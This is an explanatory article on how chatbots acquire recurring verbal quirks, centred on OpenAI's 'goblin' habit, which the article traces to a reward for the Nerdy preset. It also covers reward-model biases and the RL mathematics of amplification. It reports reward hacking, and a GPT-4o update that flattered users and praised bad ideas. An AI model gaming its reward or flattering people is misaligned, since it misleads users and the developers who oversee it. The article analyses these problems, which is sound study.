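# How personality-tuned chatbots acquire recurring verbal quirks, and how system prompts are used to suppress them

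## What a verbal quirk is, and how a chatbot gets its personality

Chatbots sometimes develop a habit of repeating a word, image or phrase when there is little reason to use it in the conversation. In spring 2026, a writer at TidBITS, a publication about Apple products, used OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, to help prepare a presentation. ChatGPT wrote that converting a PowerPoint file for Apple's Keynote was "not magic, just a tidy little file-format goblin wearing a necktie". TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) lists seven more goblins from the same conversation, including a "filesystem goblin", a "spreadsheet goblin" and some "little formatting goblins".

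A habit like this is called a verbal quirk or, by some researchers, a "verbal tic". *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of research and user reports on the models of eight developers, defines it as "a recurrent expression or discourse pattern only weakly tied to local communicative need". The expression must therefore recur, either across comparable conversations or within one long one, where the context gives little reason for it. The goblins meet both conditions, since the same creature appeared for a filesystem and a spreadsheet, which have little in common. In Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins*, a reporter who looked at one user's chat logs with agents running on GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, remarked that the model seemed to use "goblin" where a person might say "thingy".

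A high count alone doesn't prove a quirk. Technical writing has to repeat its terms, and Wu and colleagues add that explicit transitions can clarify an argument and that reassurance may suit someone who has just disclosed something personal. It helps to compare the text with other writing that serves the same purpose for the same sort of reader. A single odd word is even weaker evidence. OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT's personalities prints sample answers to the question "Could I teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket?", and one of them describes "a fuzzy chaos gremlin who enjoys smacking at balls for treats". The raccoon comes from the user's question, but the gremlin could be a quirk or just a decent joke, and nobody can tell which from one answer.

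The smallest kind of verbal quirk is a favourite word, such as "delve" or "intricate". Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Juzek and Ward identified 21 overused words, partly by comparing scientific abstracts written by people with abstracts generated by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. "Goblin" is a stranger example of a favourite word.

Then there are stock openings and closings. A sample answer about stress in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1*, the launch announcement for a model of November 2025, offers to draw up a plan and ends "Would you like me to do that?" On the help page, a user wants quick advice before a big presentation, and five of the seven sample answers open with "Right before you". (The user's own request contains the word "before", which probably accounts for some of that.)

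A rhetorical template is a sentence shape that the model fills with new words each time. The best known is "not X but Y", and the goblin with the necktie is an example. Two of the help page's answers to the nervous speaker also use it: "you're not there to impress them—you're there to inform them" and "your job isn't to impress them, it's to help them". People write such contrasts too, with good reason when somebody believes the thing being denied. Wu and colleagues point out that a real distinction and an empty flourish can have the same grammar, so a text search will find both and a reader has to sort them.

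Routine praise is approval given regardless of the merits of the question or plan. A mild example is the "Nice" that begins three of the answers in the help page's coding examples. Stronger forms blend into sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them without grounds. Wu and colleagues distinguish sycophancy from verbal quirks because a model can flatter someone once, in fresh words, and can also repeat its pet phrases while telling a user that they're wrong.

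### How a chatbot is made

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Given some text, the model uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. A chatbot therefore mentions goblins too often when its model has come to give "goblin" too high a probability in some contexts. Training sets the weights, usually in several stages.

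Pretraining comes first. Developers run the model over an enormous quantity of text from websites, books and computer code. At each position, the model assigns probabilities to the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The resulting base model can continue a recipe, a court judgment or a forum argument in the appropriate style, but it has no settled style of its own. If given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

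Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the pretrained model to answer users. People or other models write example conversations, and the algorithm again adjusts the weights slightly, this time to make the model's output more like the example answers. The model learns to imitate their wording as well as their content.

Good example answers are slow to write, and it's often easier to compare two answers than to compose one. Developers therefore collect preference data, records of which of two or more answers to the same request a person or a model judged better. From these they can train a second model, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, r. In the usual formulation, the difference between two numbers gives the predicted chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B:

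P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the judge is equally likely to prefer either one. If one answer leads by a point, the chance that the judge prefers it is about 73 per cent. The formula has no separate term for the judge's reasons, so if judges tend to like cheerful answers, the reward model will tend to score cheerfulness highly, whether or not anyone intended to reward it.

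In reinforcement learning (RL), the chatbot's model then writes many answers of its own, called rollouts, rather than copying examples. A reward signal scores each answer, and the algorithm makes the wording of higher-scoring answers more likely and that of lower-scoring answers less likely. The signal may come from a reward model or from a more mechanical test, such as whether a piece of code runs.

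The effect on a chatbot's manner can be drastic. In *Lecture 13* of a course on training language models after pretraining, Lambert recalls an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that OpenAI had tuned on users' thumbs-up ratings. The update made the model praise everything, even bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

In practice, the output of a later training stage can become the input of an earlier one. *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI's own account of the creature habit, describes how rollouts from reinforcement learning were reused as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

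### Where the personality comes in

A model's persona is the character and manner it shows in a given context. Its default persona is the one it shows when no system prompt specifies another, and it comes mostly from the training stages after pretraining.

Developers call the deliberate shaping of a chatbot's personality "character training". According to Lambert, it applies existing training methods to the manner of the answers. Some of the work consists of removing stock phrases like "Certainly" from the training data. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, added a stage of character training with Claude 3 in 2024. Amanda Askell, who worked on it, described the procedure in an interview that Lambert quotes. She wrote out traits that the model should have. The model then generated questions that might bring out a trait, answered them, and ranked its own answers by how well they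 fitted the trait. The rankings serve as preference data, so no human has to judge the answers.

Most of this work happens inside companies, but in 2025 Maiya, Bartsch, Lambert and Hubinger published an open version of the method, with code and data. They wrote descriptions of several personas, then trained models on preference pairs and on text in which a model reflects on its own character. One of Lambert's slides compares how different versions of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, respond when asked where to buy steroids. The original simply declines. The versions with a trained persona also decline, but the sarcastic one mentions Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one explains how rivers carve stone. The river image came with the poetic style, not from the question, but we can't tell from a single answer whether the model would keep using it.

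The other way to give a chatbot a persona is to ask for one. Lambert's example is a request to write an email "acting as a burnt out employee". Companies have turned such requests into personality presets, which are styles that users select in the settings. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's early presets included Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, and that the GPT-5.1 update of November 2025 added Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid and Quirky. *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, which Simo wrote as an OpenAI executive at that launch, gives the full list, including "cynical" and "nerdy", and stresses that the model has the same capabilities under every preset. A month later, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, OpenAI let users separately increase or decrease warmth, enthusiasm, emoji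 and the use of headers and lists. Nerdy is no longer among the presets.

According to the help page, a preset should affect how ChatGPT talks to the user but not the things the user asks it to produce, so a person who has selected Friendly and asks for code to calculate shipping costs should get ordinary code. The description of a preset's conversational style can be quite open. Quirky's includes "creative metaphors, stories, or thought experiments", but the model has to come up with the metaphors itself.

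The Nerdy preset sent a piece of text along with the user's question, but OpenAI had also trained its models for the feature, using a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy manner. The company traces the goblin quirk to that reward.

### System prompts and custom instructions

The text that gives a chatbot its persona in a conversation is usually a system prompt, which a developer or operator places before the user's first message to steer the model. Users don't normally see it. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with a system prompt, which supplies current information, encourages certain behaviour and is revised from time to time. Anthropic publishes one version for each current model but does not publish others, including the one for chats with web search on. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reproduces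 such a prompt, which begins with the model's name and its place in the company's range, facts that a model can't reliably supply from its training.

Whoever runs the product writes the system prompt. OpenAI writes it for ChatGPT, while a company that builds a service on the same model through the programming interface (API) writes its own. Terms vary. OpenAI calls one layer the "developer prompt", and in Codex, its coding agent, the text is called "base instructions".

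OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality*, a guide for such developers, shows how much a prompt can change a chatbot's responses. Its sample programs all call one model, GPT-5.2, with a different instruction text for each personality. The "efficient" text forbids opinions, emojis, greetings and closing remarks, and the model answers a request for a tomato soup shopping list with only a list of ingredients. The "professional" text specifies formal business usage, and the model produces a memo on travel expenses with a subject line and a signature block. The requests also differ, so the examples are not a controlled test of the instructions.

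Custom instructions are the user's counterpart to the system prompt. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes them as a way to tell ChatGPT what it should know about you and how you'd like it to respond. They apply to one person's conversations, whereas a system prompt applies to everybody who uses the product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives the limit as 1,500 characters on the cheapest plans and 5,000 on the others, and points API developers to the system message for a similar effect. Claude's apps have an equivalent called "user preferences" and a separate feature for writing style. The TidBITS writer tried to stop the goblins with a paragraph of custom instructions that demanded a direct, factual style and ended "And don't mention goblins!"

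The system prompt, custom instructions and conversation all reach the model as text, and they can contradict each other. OpenAI trains its models to resolve these conflicts by ranking the sources of instructions. The Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that covers instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. According to Lambert's summary, the December 2025 version of the Model Spec ranked developers above users.

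All these texts change the model's input and leave its weights alone. The probability of any answer depends on both:

P(answer | input, weights)

Training changes a model's weights, while a system prompt changes only its input. If the developer deletes the prompt, it has no effect on the next conversation. A prompt also affects only the product that sends it, so Anthropic's revisions to the prompt in its apps don't affect the API. Anyone can rewrite a prompt in minutes. Changing the weights takes further training, but the change then applies wherever that version of the model is used.

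The two also differ in how well they hold. Lambert describes prompting as going surprisingly far without being stable, and the open character-training study bears this out. Its researchers told models to break out of character and used a classifier to check which persona the answers still showed. Personas that rested on a system prompt broke easily, while personas from fine-tuning mostly survived. (Steering, a third method, adds numbers to the model's internal activity while it runs and leaves the weights as they are. Its results varied from one model to the next.)

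Prompts and weights affect each other over time. A model follows a system prompt only because it was trained to follow instructions, and what people write in prompts can influence later training. OpenAI says it uses information from custom instructions to improve its models unless the user opts out. Within a single conversation, though, the weights stay fixed. An instruction to avoid goblins only adds a sentence to the input. That sentence has to counteract the habit in every conversation, because whatever made goblins likely is still in the weights.

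## The goblin case in OpenAI's models

The fullest account of the goblin case is OpenAI's post of 29 April 2026. It draws on chat traffic, training data and reward scores that only the company can see, so outsiders can't reproduce its counts, though they can question its reasoning.

### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked for particular verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked colleagues to include those two words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI says the increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

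The habit may be older than that, as OpenAI concedes with a link to a Reddit thread about what ChatGPT calls people. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that by the end of April 2026 some users had been noticing the creatures for at least a year. OpenAI doesn't say when it began using the reward it blames, so it's unclear whether the reward started the habit or strengthened an existing one.

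The goblins became hard to ignore with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. In the Hacker News post *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, pants2 complained that the word came up in "almost every conversation" and quoted three examples from four messages of one chat: "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast", "hiding exclusions like little goblins" and "But here's the important goblin". One commenter suggested that "goblin" is a compact way to say that a system has hidden, unpredictable complexity, much as engineers talk of gremlins in a machine. Another suspected a watermark, a pattern that a developer plants so that people can recognise a model's output. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* reports that goblins also turned up in generated images when the request had nothing to do with them.

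OpenAI had also noticed the increase, and its second internal analysis linked the increase to the Nerdy preset. The company retired Nerdy in mid-March. Mentions of goblins and gremlins then dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version of the model that reasons before it answers.

Mentions of the creatures rose again with GPT-5.5, which came out in late April. They were more frequent than in GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy preset. OpenAI says it had started training the model before it found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added a line to the agent's base instructions forbidding talk of creatures unless they are relevant.

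### The Nerdy prompt

Nerdy's system prompt began "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human." It called for passionate enthusiasm about truth, philosophy and the scientific method, and included the instruction "You must undercut pretension through playful use of language." It also told the model to treat the world as strange, enjoy that strangeness, and take on weighty subjects without "self-seriousness".

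The extract of the prompt that OpenAI published, which has two cuts, doesn't mention goblins or any other creature. A model could have followed these instructions by using puns or anecdotes about physicists. OpenAI says the prompt "partially explained the quirkiness", and the rest of its inquiry concerns what the prompt doesn't explain.

### How OpenAI looked for the cause

The first clue came from sorting ChatGPT's responses by preset. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5 per cent of responses therefore contained the remaining 33.3 per cent of mentions. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses shows how much more often the word came up under Nerdy:

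Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7

All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.342

Ratio: 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

Per response, goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere. As an invented example, suppose that 100,000 responses contained 300 goblin mentions. About 200 would be in the 2,500 Nerdy responses, a rate of eight per hundred, and the other 100 would be in the remaining 97,500, a rate of roughly one per thousand. If there were only 30 mentions in total, both rates would be a tenth as high but the ratio would still be 78, so nobody can calculate the actual rates from OpenAI's percentages.

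OpenAI argued that a general internet trend of mentioning goblins would have spread more evenly across the presets. That seems right, but it doesn't establish the cause. People who choose a preset called Nerdy may talk about fantasy games more than other people do. If Nerdy's answers were longer than average, they were also more likely to mention goblins.

A chart in OpenAI's post breaks the rise down by preset, comparing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4, and is the source of the 3,881 per cent figure that appeared in news coverage. Northeastern Global News reproduces the chart, and PC Gamer's report on the post lists some of the smaller figures.

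| Preset | Change in goblin mentions, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881.4% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737.3% | 8.4 |
| Cynical | +452.9% | 5.5 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient and Professional | little change or a slight fall | about 1 |

Goblin use rose most in the presets that invite jokes and hardly changed in the two businesslike ones. The chart also suggests that the very large gap between Nerdy and everything else was recent. If the chart compares rates rather than raw counts, and if goblin use outside Nerdy rose about as much overall as it did in Default, then Nerdy had only about three times the goblin rate of the rest under GPT-5.2 (78 × 1.64 / 39.8 ≈ 3.2). Unless OpenAI rewrote the prompt in between, something in the models must have changed. OpenAI likewise suspected that training models to follow personality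 instructions was amplifying the goblins, because they seemed to become more common from release to release.

The company then examined the training itself, using Codex to help compare reinforcement learning rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that contained neither. Comparing answers to the same request removes the worry about fantasy fans. The Nerdy reward signal stood out immediately because it consistently favoured the outputs with creatures in them.

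OpenAI reports this preference as "positive uplift in 76.2% of datasets", meaning that in that share of datasets, outputs with a creature word scored higher than outputs to the same problem without one. The figure doesn't measure how often goblins appeared in answers or how much they raised scores, so a dataset in which creature words added a hundredth of a point counts as much as one in which they added three points.

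OpenAI also does not give the number of datasets. A result of 76.2 per cent could mean 16 out of 21 or 160 out of 210, and the larger sample would be much stronger evidence of a consistent preference. The reward may also have favoured playfulness in general rather than goblins in particular. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful overall than one without, and OpenAI describes no test in which it changed only the creature.

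The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it didn't explain why goblins appeared in other conversations. OpenAI tracked how often the words came up during training, in samples with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. In an invented example, if the rate with the prompt went from 20 to 40 mentions per thousand answers, the rate without it might go from one to about two. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

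This result is hard to reconcile with the chart of presets, in which mentions of goblins rose by 64 per cent under Default and almost fortyfold under Nerdy, rather than at about the same rate. The result comes from samples taken during training, while the chart compares released models in public use, and further training may have reduced the mentions under Default in between. OpenAI doesn't discuss the mismatch or name the model whose training it tracked. The training samples are good evidence that goblins spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, but weak evidence of how far they had spread by the time the public used the model.

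OpenAI also searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin", which fits its theory that rewarded answers had re-entered the training data. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The Codex ban names these six creatures but not frogs.

The Nerdy reward is a likely cause of much of the increase, but OpenAI left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the size of its effect. It gives no absolute rates, so readers can't tell whether a typical user saw goblins mentioned every day or once a year. It doesn't explain how the reward worked, such as whether a reward model scored answers against a written description of the personality or learned from preference data. It says the reward was part of reinforcement learning, but not which algorithm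 it used or how much the reward counted relative to others. In *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, Bogdanovici also notes the lack of confidence intervals and of any breakdown by type of task, and wants to know how much of the effect came from the prompt, the reward and the reused training data. Users may also have contributed by picking up the model's vocabulary and typing it back.

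### How the public found out

Most people learned about the models' habit of mentioning goblins through OpenAI's attempt to suppress it. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex CLI, the command-line version of its coding agent, on GitHub, including the base instructions for GPT-5.5. According to Ars Technica, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*, the ban on goblins became public on GitHub the week the model was released and appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions.

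A post by the X user arb8020 then brought the line to wider attention. On 28 April, the programmer Willison (2026) quoted it on a blog about language models. The same day, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, reasoned in a post that the model would presumably mention goblins a lot without the line, since developers usually keep system prompts as short as possible. His post appears in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

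Barron Roth, a product manager at Google, searched his logs of conversations with agents running on GPT-5.5. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Became So Obsessed With Goblins That OpenAI Had to Intervene* quotes him telling the Wall Street Journal that he counted more than 20 unprompted mentions of goblins, including a flaw in his code that the model called a "classic little goblin". Gizmodo reports that Nick Pash, who works on Codex at OpenAI, replied to Roth that "this is indeed one of the reasons" for the instruction. Some people suspected a publicity stunt. Pash wrote that "it really isn't a marketing gimmick", though OpenAI's staff clearly enjoyed the attention. Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that Codex was having "a ChatGPT moment", then corrected this to "a goblin moment".

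Arena, a company that lets people compare the answers of different models, posted a plot of how often successive GPT models had used "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words in its own traffic. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, states that Arena had given the models no instruction about gremlins. The plot is therefore evidence of the habit independent of OpenAI's count, although it can't show what caused it.

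The essay also shows how easily a test can miss a quirk. Its author spent about an hour trying to get five GPT models to mention goblins, asking each model every question ten times. Asked to name a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, while the older GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" half the time. When the models were asked what they would want to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure, only two of the 50 answers mentioned goblins. These runs had no system prompt. With the Codex prompt, which includes the ban, none of the answers to the fantasy question mentioned them. The author took the results as evidence against the goblins being a side effect of training, and leaned slightly towards explaining them as a weak tendency that coding personas sometimes bring out.

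OpenAI's explanation, published soon afterwards, contradicted the small tests. The tests probably missed the habit because they consisted of single requests for creatures and favourite words, whereas the models used creatures as metaphors for bugs, files and legal clauses. One reader of the essay, whose custom instructions asked for a wry sense of humour, told GPT-5.5 that a goblin joke had gone down well, and "goblins and tiny hats" then appeared in every other turn.

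### A harmless oddity or a warning

Some people liked the goblins. Engadget's writer would rather OpenAI didn't use its new tools for finding and fixing such behaviour: "Keep AI weird, I say." A Slashdot commenter objected to the ban, arguing that people have blamed gremlins for faulty machinery since at least the Second World War. OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" can be charming, and its post includes a command for starting Codex without the ban.

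The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* also refers in its headline to "a deeper problem in AI training". Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made that case to Northeastern Global News. He said a company may have a rich idea of what "nerdy" means, while the model optimises for it very narrowly. Companies also commit whole data centres to months-long training runs and may not discover an unwanted habit until the end. GPT-5.5 fits this description well. Riedl's account of the reward fits less well, because he describes it as user feedback, whereas OpenAI blames a signal it designed for the preset and doesn't mention user ratings.

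*The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay from May 2026, takes its title from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI system that has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and converts every available resource into them. The essay calls the goblins the cleanest evidence so far for the mechanism behind such arguments, in which a system finds an unintended shortcut to whatever its training rewards. It also acknowledges that this mechanism is more modest than the conclusions people draw from it. The goblin case supports the existence of the mechanism, since rewarding a playful style seems to have strengthened a verbal habit that nobody wanted. It offers no evidence that a model would seize resources, or resist when its developers changed the reward.

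The way OpenAI found the habit is a better reason for concern. By its own account, users had complained about something broader, and one researcher happened to ask colleagues to count two words; no failed evaluation or odd training metric had revealed the habit. It helped that "goblin" is a conspicuous word. In the pants2 thread, a commenter recalled that ChatGPT had once overused "verdant", which is much easier to overlook.

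## How a reward for style becomes a habit of wording

In OpenAI's explanation of the goblins, a score the company designed to encourage a nerdy manner ended up favouring answers that mention goblins and gremlins.

In reinforcement learning, the judge scores answers from their text alone and can't observe whether a reader laughed. Some words appear more often in playful answers than in dull ones, so a judge that has learned to recognise playful writing will tend to score answers that use them somewhat higher. A real joke can also raise the score, but one that suits a question about tax law is hard to write and useless for the next question. The phrase "little goblin" is short and fits almost anything. If both raise the score by the same amount, the phrase will appear in far more of the high-scoring answers because the model can produce it far more often.

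Similarly, a reward for warm answers might encourage close attention to what the user said, or it might just encourage phrases like "I hear you". Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises a score without improving what the developer wanted to measure.

### What reward models favour

A very good judge would see through a cheap goblin. The reward models that researchers have been able to test are not that good.

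In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies, roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens depending on the model, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The smallest model gave "LOVE" 4.56 points, "love" 4.34 and "sonder" 4.22. Under the preference formula given earlier, a judge should pick "LOVE" over "love" about 55 per cent of the time. Rankings differed a great deal between reward models, even between some from the same developer, so a word that scores well with one may gain nothing with another. A word's score as a whole answer also doesn't measure how much it adds to a paragraph's score.

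In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite longer answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. In the jargon version, a statement that exercise helps to maintain healthy blood pressure became a statement that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Four reward models scored the resulting pairs of answers, and people judged 100 pairs for each feature. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

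In the data used to train these reward models, when only one answer in a pair used jargon, people chose that answer 54.4 per cent of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues think the reward models turned small imbalances like this into much stronger preferences.

Newer reward models have similar problems. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, most of them near the top of the rankings. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in picking it by 22.6 per cent on average. An older model favoured long answers. The developers of several newer models had tried to remove that preference but overcorrected, so these models marked long answers down and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. All five also gave higher or lower scores to text that resembled the output of particular language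 models. The correlations between resemblance and score averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

RM-Bench, a test for reward models, includes "hard" pairs of answers, in which the better answer has the lower level of style, according to *BiasReducer* (2026). An ordinary reward model in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) picked the better answer in 87.6 per cent of the easy pairs but only 42.0 per cent of the hard ones, which is worse than chance. *SteerRM* (2026) likewise describes many reward models as close to chance on the hard pairs.

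The work closest to verbal quirks proper is *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026), which studies the Mandarin version of "not X but Y". The researchers reordered answers that used the pattern as "Y, not X", which keeps the content. Where the context didn't call for the contrast, three of five reward models still scored the original order higher in 68 to 77 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties. A fourth showed a weaker preference for the original order, and the fifth favoured the reordered version.

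Peng and colleagues also used two general-purpose language models as judges. Both favoured the original over a version without the rejected X, one clearly and the other barely, and neither preference was stronger when the contrast was needed. One answer rejected "because he finally won" as the reason Lionel Messi was a World Cup champion, though nobody had suggested that reason. The judge described this answer as "slightly odd logically" but preferred it because it "reads smoothly and passionately".

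### How a small preference grows

In the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, these biases have an exponential effect on a model's wording, so a slight preference can produce a strong habit.

Developers rarely maximise the score alone, because the model may then exploit the reward model's errors, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a starting model, often the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. For a request x, training then tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

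average of r(x, y) − β × average of log(p(y) / p₀(y))

Here y is a possible answer and r(x, y) is its score. The starting model gives y the probability p₀(y), and the model in training gives it p(y). Both averages run over answers drawn from the model in training. The second average, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as it moves away from the starting model. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets how strong the penalty is. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started, even when moving further would raise the score.

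*EXACT* (2026) derives the best possible set of probabilities, or "policy". Setting the derivative for each p(y) to zero, with a constant λ to make the probabilities add up to one, gives

r(x, y) − β × (log(p(y) / p₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

and solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

where exp(a) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power a, and Z is whatever number makes the total one. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. An answer that starts at exactly zero stays there, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, so under this formula a reward can only strengthen something that the model might already have written. That is a weak restriction, because language models give nearly every word some small probability.

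Now sort the answers into those that contain "goblin" and those that don't. Suppose that scores vary in the same way within both groups, except that the goblin answers score d points higher. Dividing one group's total probability by the other's makes Z cancel out and leaves

odds after training = odds before training × exp(d / β)

The odds are the probability that an answer contains the word divided by the probability that it doesn't. If the word starts in 0.1 per cent of answers, the odds are 1 to 999. With d/β = 3, the odds rise by a factor of e³, about 20, and the word ends up in about 2 per cent of answers. A fortyfold rise, like the one in goblin mentions under Nerdy between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, would take a d/β of about 3.7 if the word stayed rare.

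The average uplift d gives the right multiplier only if the two groups' score distributions have the same shape. The exact multiplier is the average of exp(r/β) in one group divided by the same average in the other, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that a few very high scores can dominate it. Suppose β is 1 and every answer without a goblin scores 0. Of the answers with a goblin, nine in ten score −0.5 and one in ten scores 4. Goblin answers then average −0.05, slightly below the rest, yet the odds of a goblin rise sixfold.

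Some training runs also periodically replace the starting model with the current one, which restarts the penalty from there. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, k such rounds of training have the same effect as dividing β by k. In the goblin example, a second round would double the exponent from 3 to 6 and raise the share of answers containing the word from 2 per cent to about 29 per cent.

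### One training step

The formula describes the end point of ideal training. Real training moves towards it in many small updates, and some algorithms make tiny differences in score count for more than the formula suggests. One is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same request, and the algorithm gives each answer an "advantage", which determines how strongly the update pushes its probability up or down:

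advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose seven of eight answers score 0.5, and the eighth, which has a goblin in it, scores 0.6. The mean is 0.5125 and the standard deviation is about 0.0331. The goblin answer is 0.0875 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.0875 / 0.0331, which is the square root of 7, or about 2.65. Each of the others has an advantage of about −0.38.

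If the goblin answer had scored only 0.501, its distance from the mean and the standard deviation would both have been a hundred times smaller, and the advantage would still have been the square root of 7. (Programs usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, so the gap can't shrink indefinitely without having an effect. Dividing by seven rather than eight when calculating the standard deviation gives 2.47 instead.)

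In the basic version of GRPO, every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so this update pushes up "the" as much as "goblin". But over thousands of groups, the upward and downward pushes roughly cancel for a word that appears equally often in high-scoring and low-scoring answers, while a word that appears a little more often in the high-scoring ones gets a net push upward.

Both calculations are only illustrations, because OpenAI hasn't published its algorithm, its value of β or the size of d.

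### "Delve" and "nuanced"

Long before the goblins appeared, researchers had asked whether human feedback caused ChatGPT's overuse of "delve". In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and found that the frequency of "delves" had risen from 0.21 per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. They listed possible reasons why language models overuse such words, including the training text, the model's design, the request for scientific prose and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

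To test the last of these, they asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts, one with several of the overused words and one without. Over 607 ratings, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.17). Participants did mark down abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, possibly because they already associated it with AI. The method was also flawed because the researchers had told ChatGPT to work the words in, which can make an abstract worse for other reasons.

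Juzek and Ward's next study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), first compared two versions of a small model from Meta, Llama 3.2 3B. The Base version has had only pretraining, while the Instruct version has also learned from human preferences. Both were given the first halves of the same 9,853 abstracts to continue. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 occurrences per million words in Base to 51.4 in Instruct, an increase of more than 8,300 per cent, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. That percentage is imprecise, because 0.6 per million in a sample of 2.3 million words is only one or two occurrences. The method also flagged "radar", apparently because a few of the abstracts were about radar.

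The researchers then generated hundreds of versions of each of 50 other abstracts and selected 30 pairs of similar length, in which one version had many of the words that Instruct favoured and the other had few. They left out notorious words such as "delve". They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire the workers who rate answers, and kept 4,039 ratings after discarding those from careless participants. Participants preferred the version with more of the favoured words in 52.4 per cent of these ratings.

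Even a preference this small could have a large effect after training. Under the preference formula, 52.4 per cent corresponds to a score gap of about 0.096. If a reward model learned exactly that gap and β were 0.03, training would multiply the odds of the favoured kind of abstract by about 25.

But the preference is less certain than the reported significance (p < 0.01) suggests. That test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. The paper's second analysis, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, also gives 52.4 per cent, but the published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the true value could well be 50. The theory also doesn't fit "nuanced", the most inflated word. When the wordier version contained it, people chose that version only 46.6 per cent of the time.

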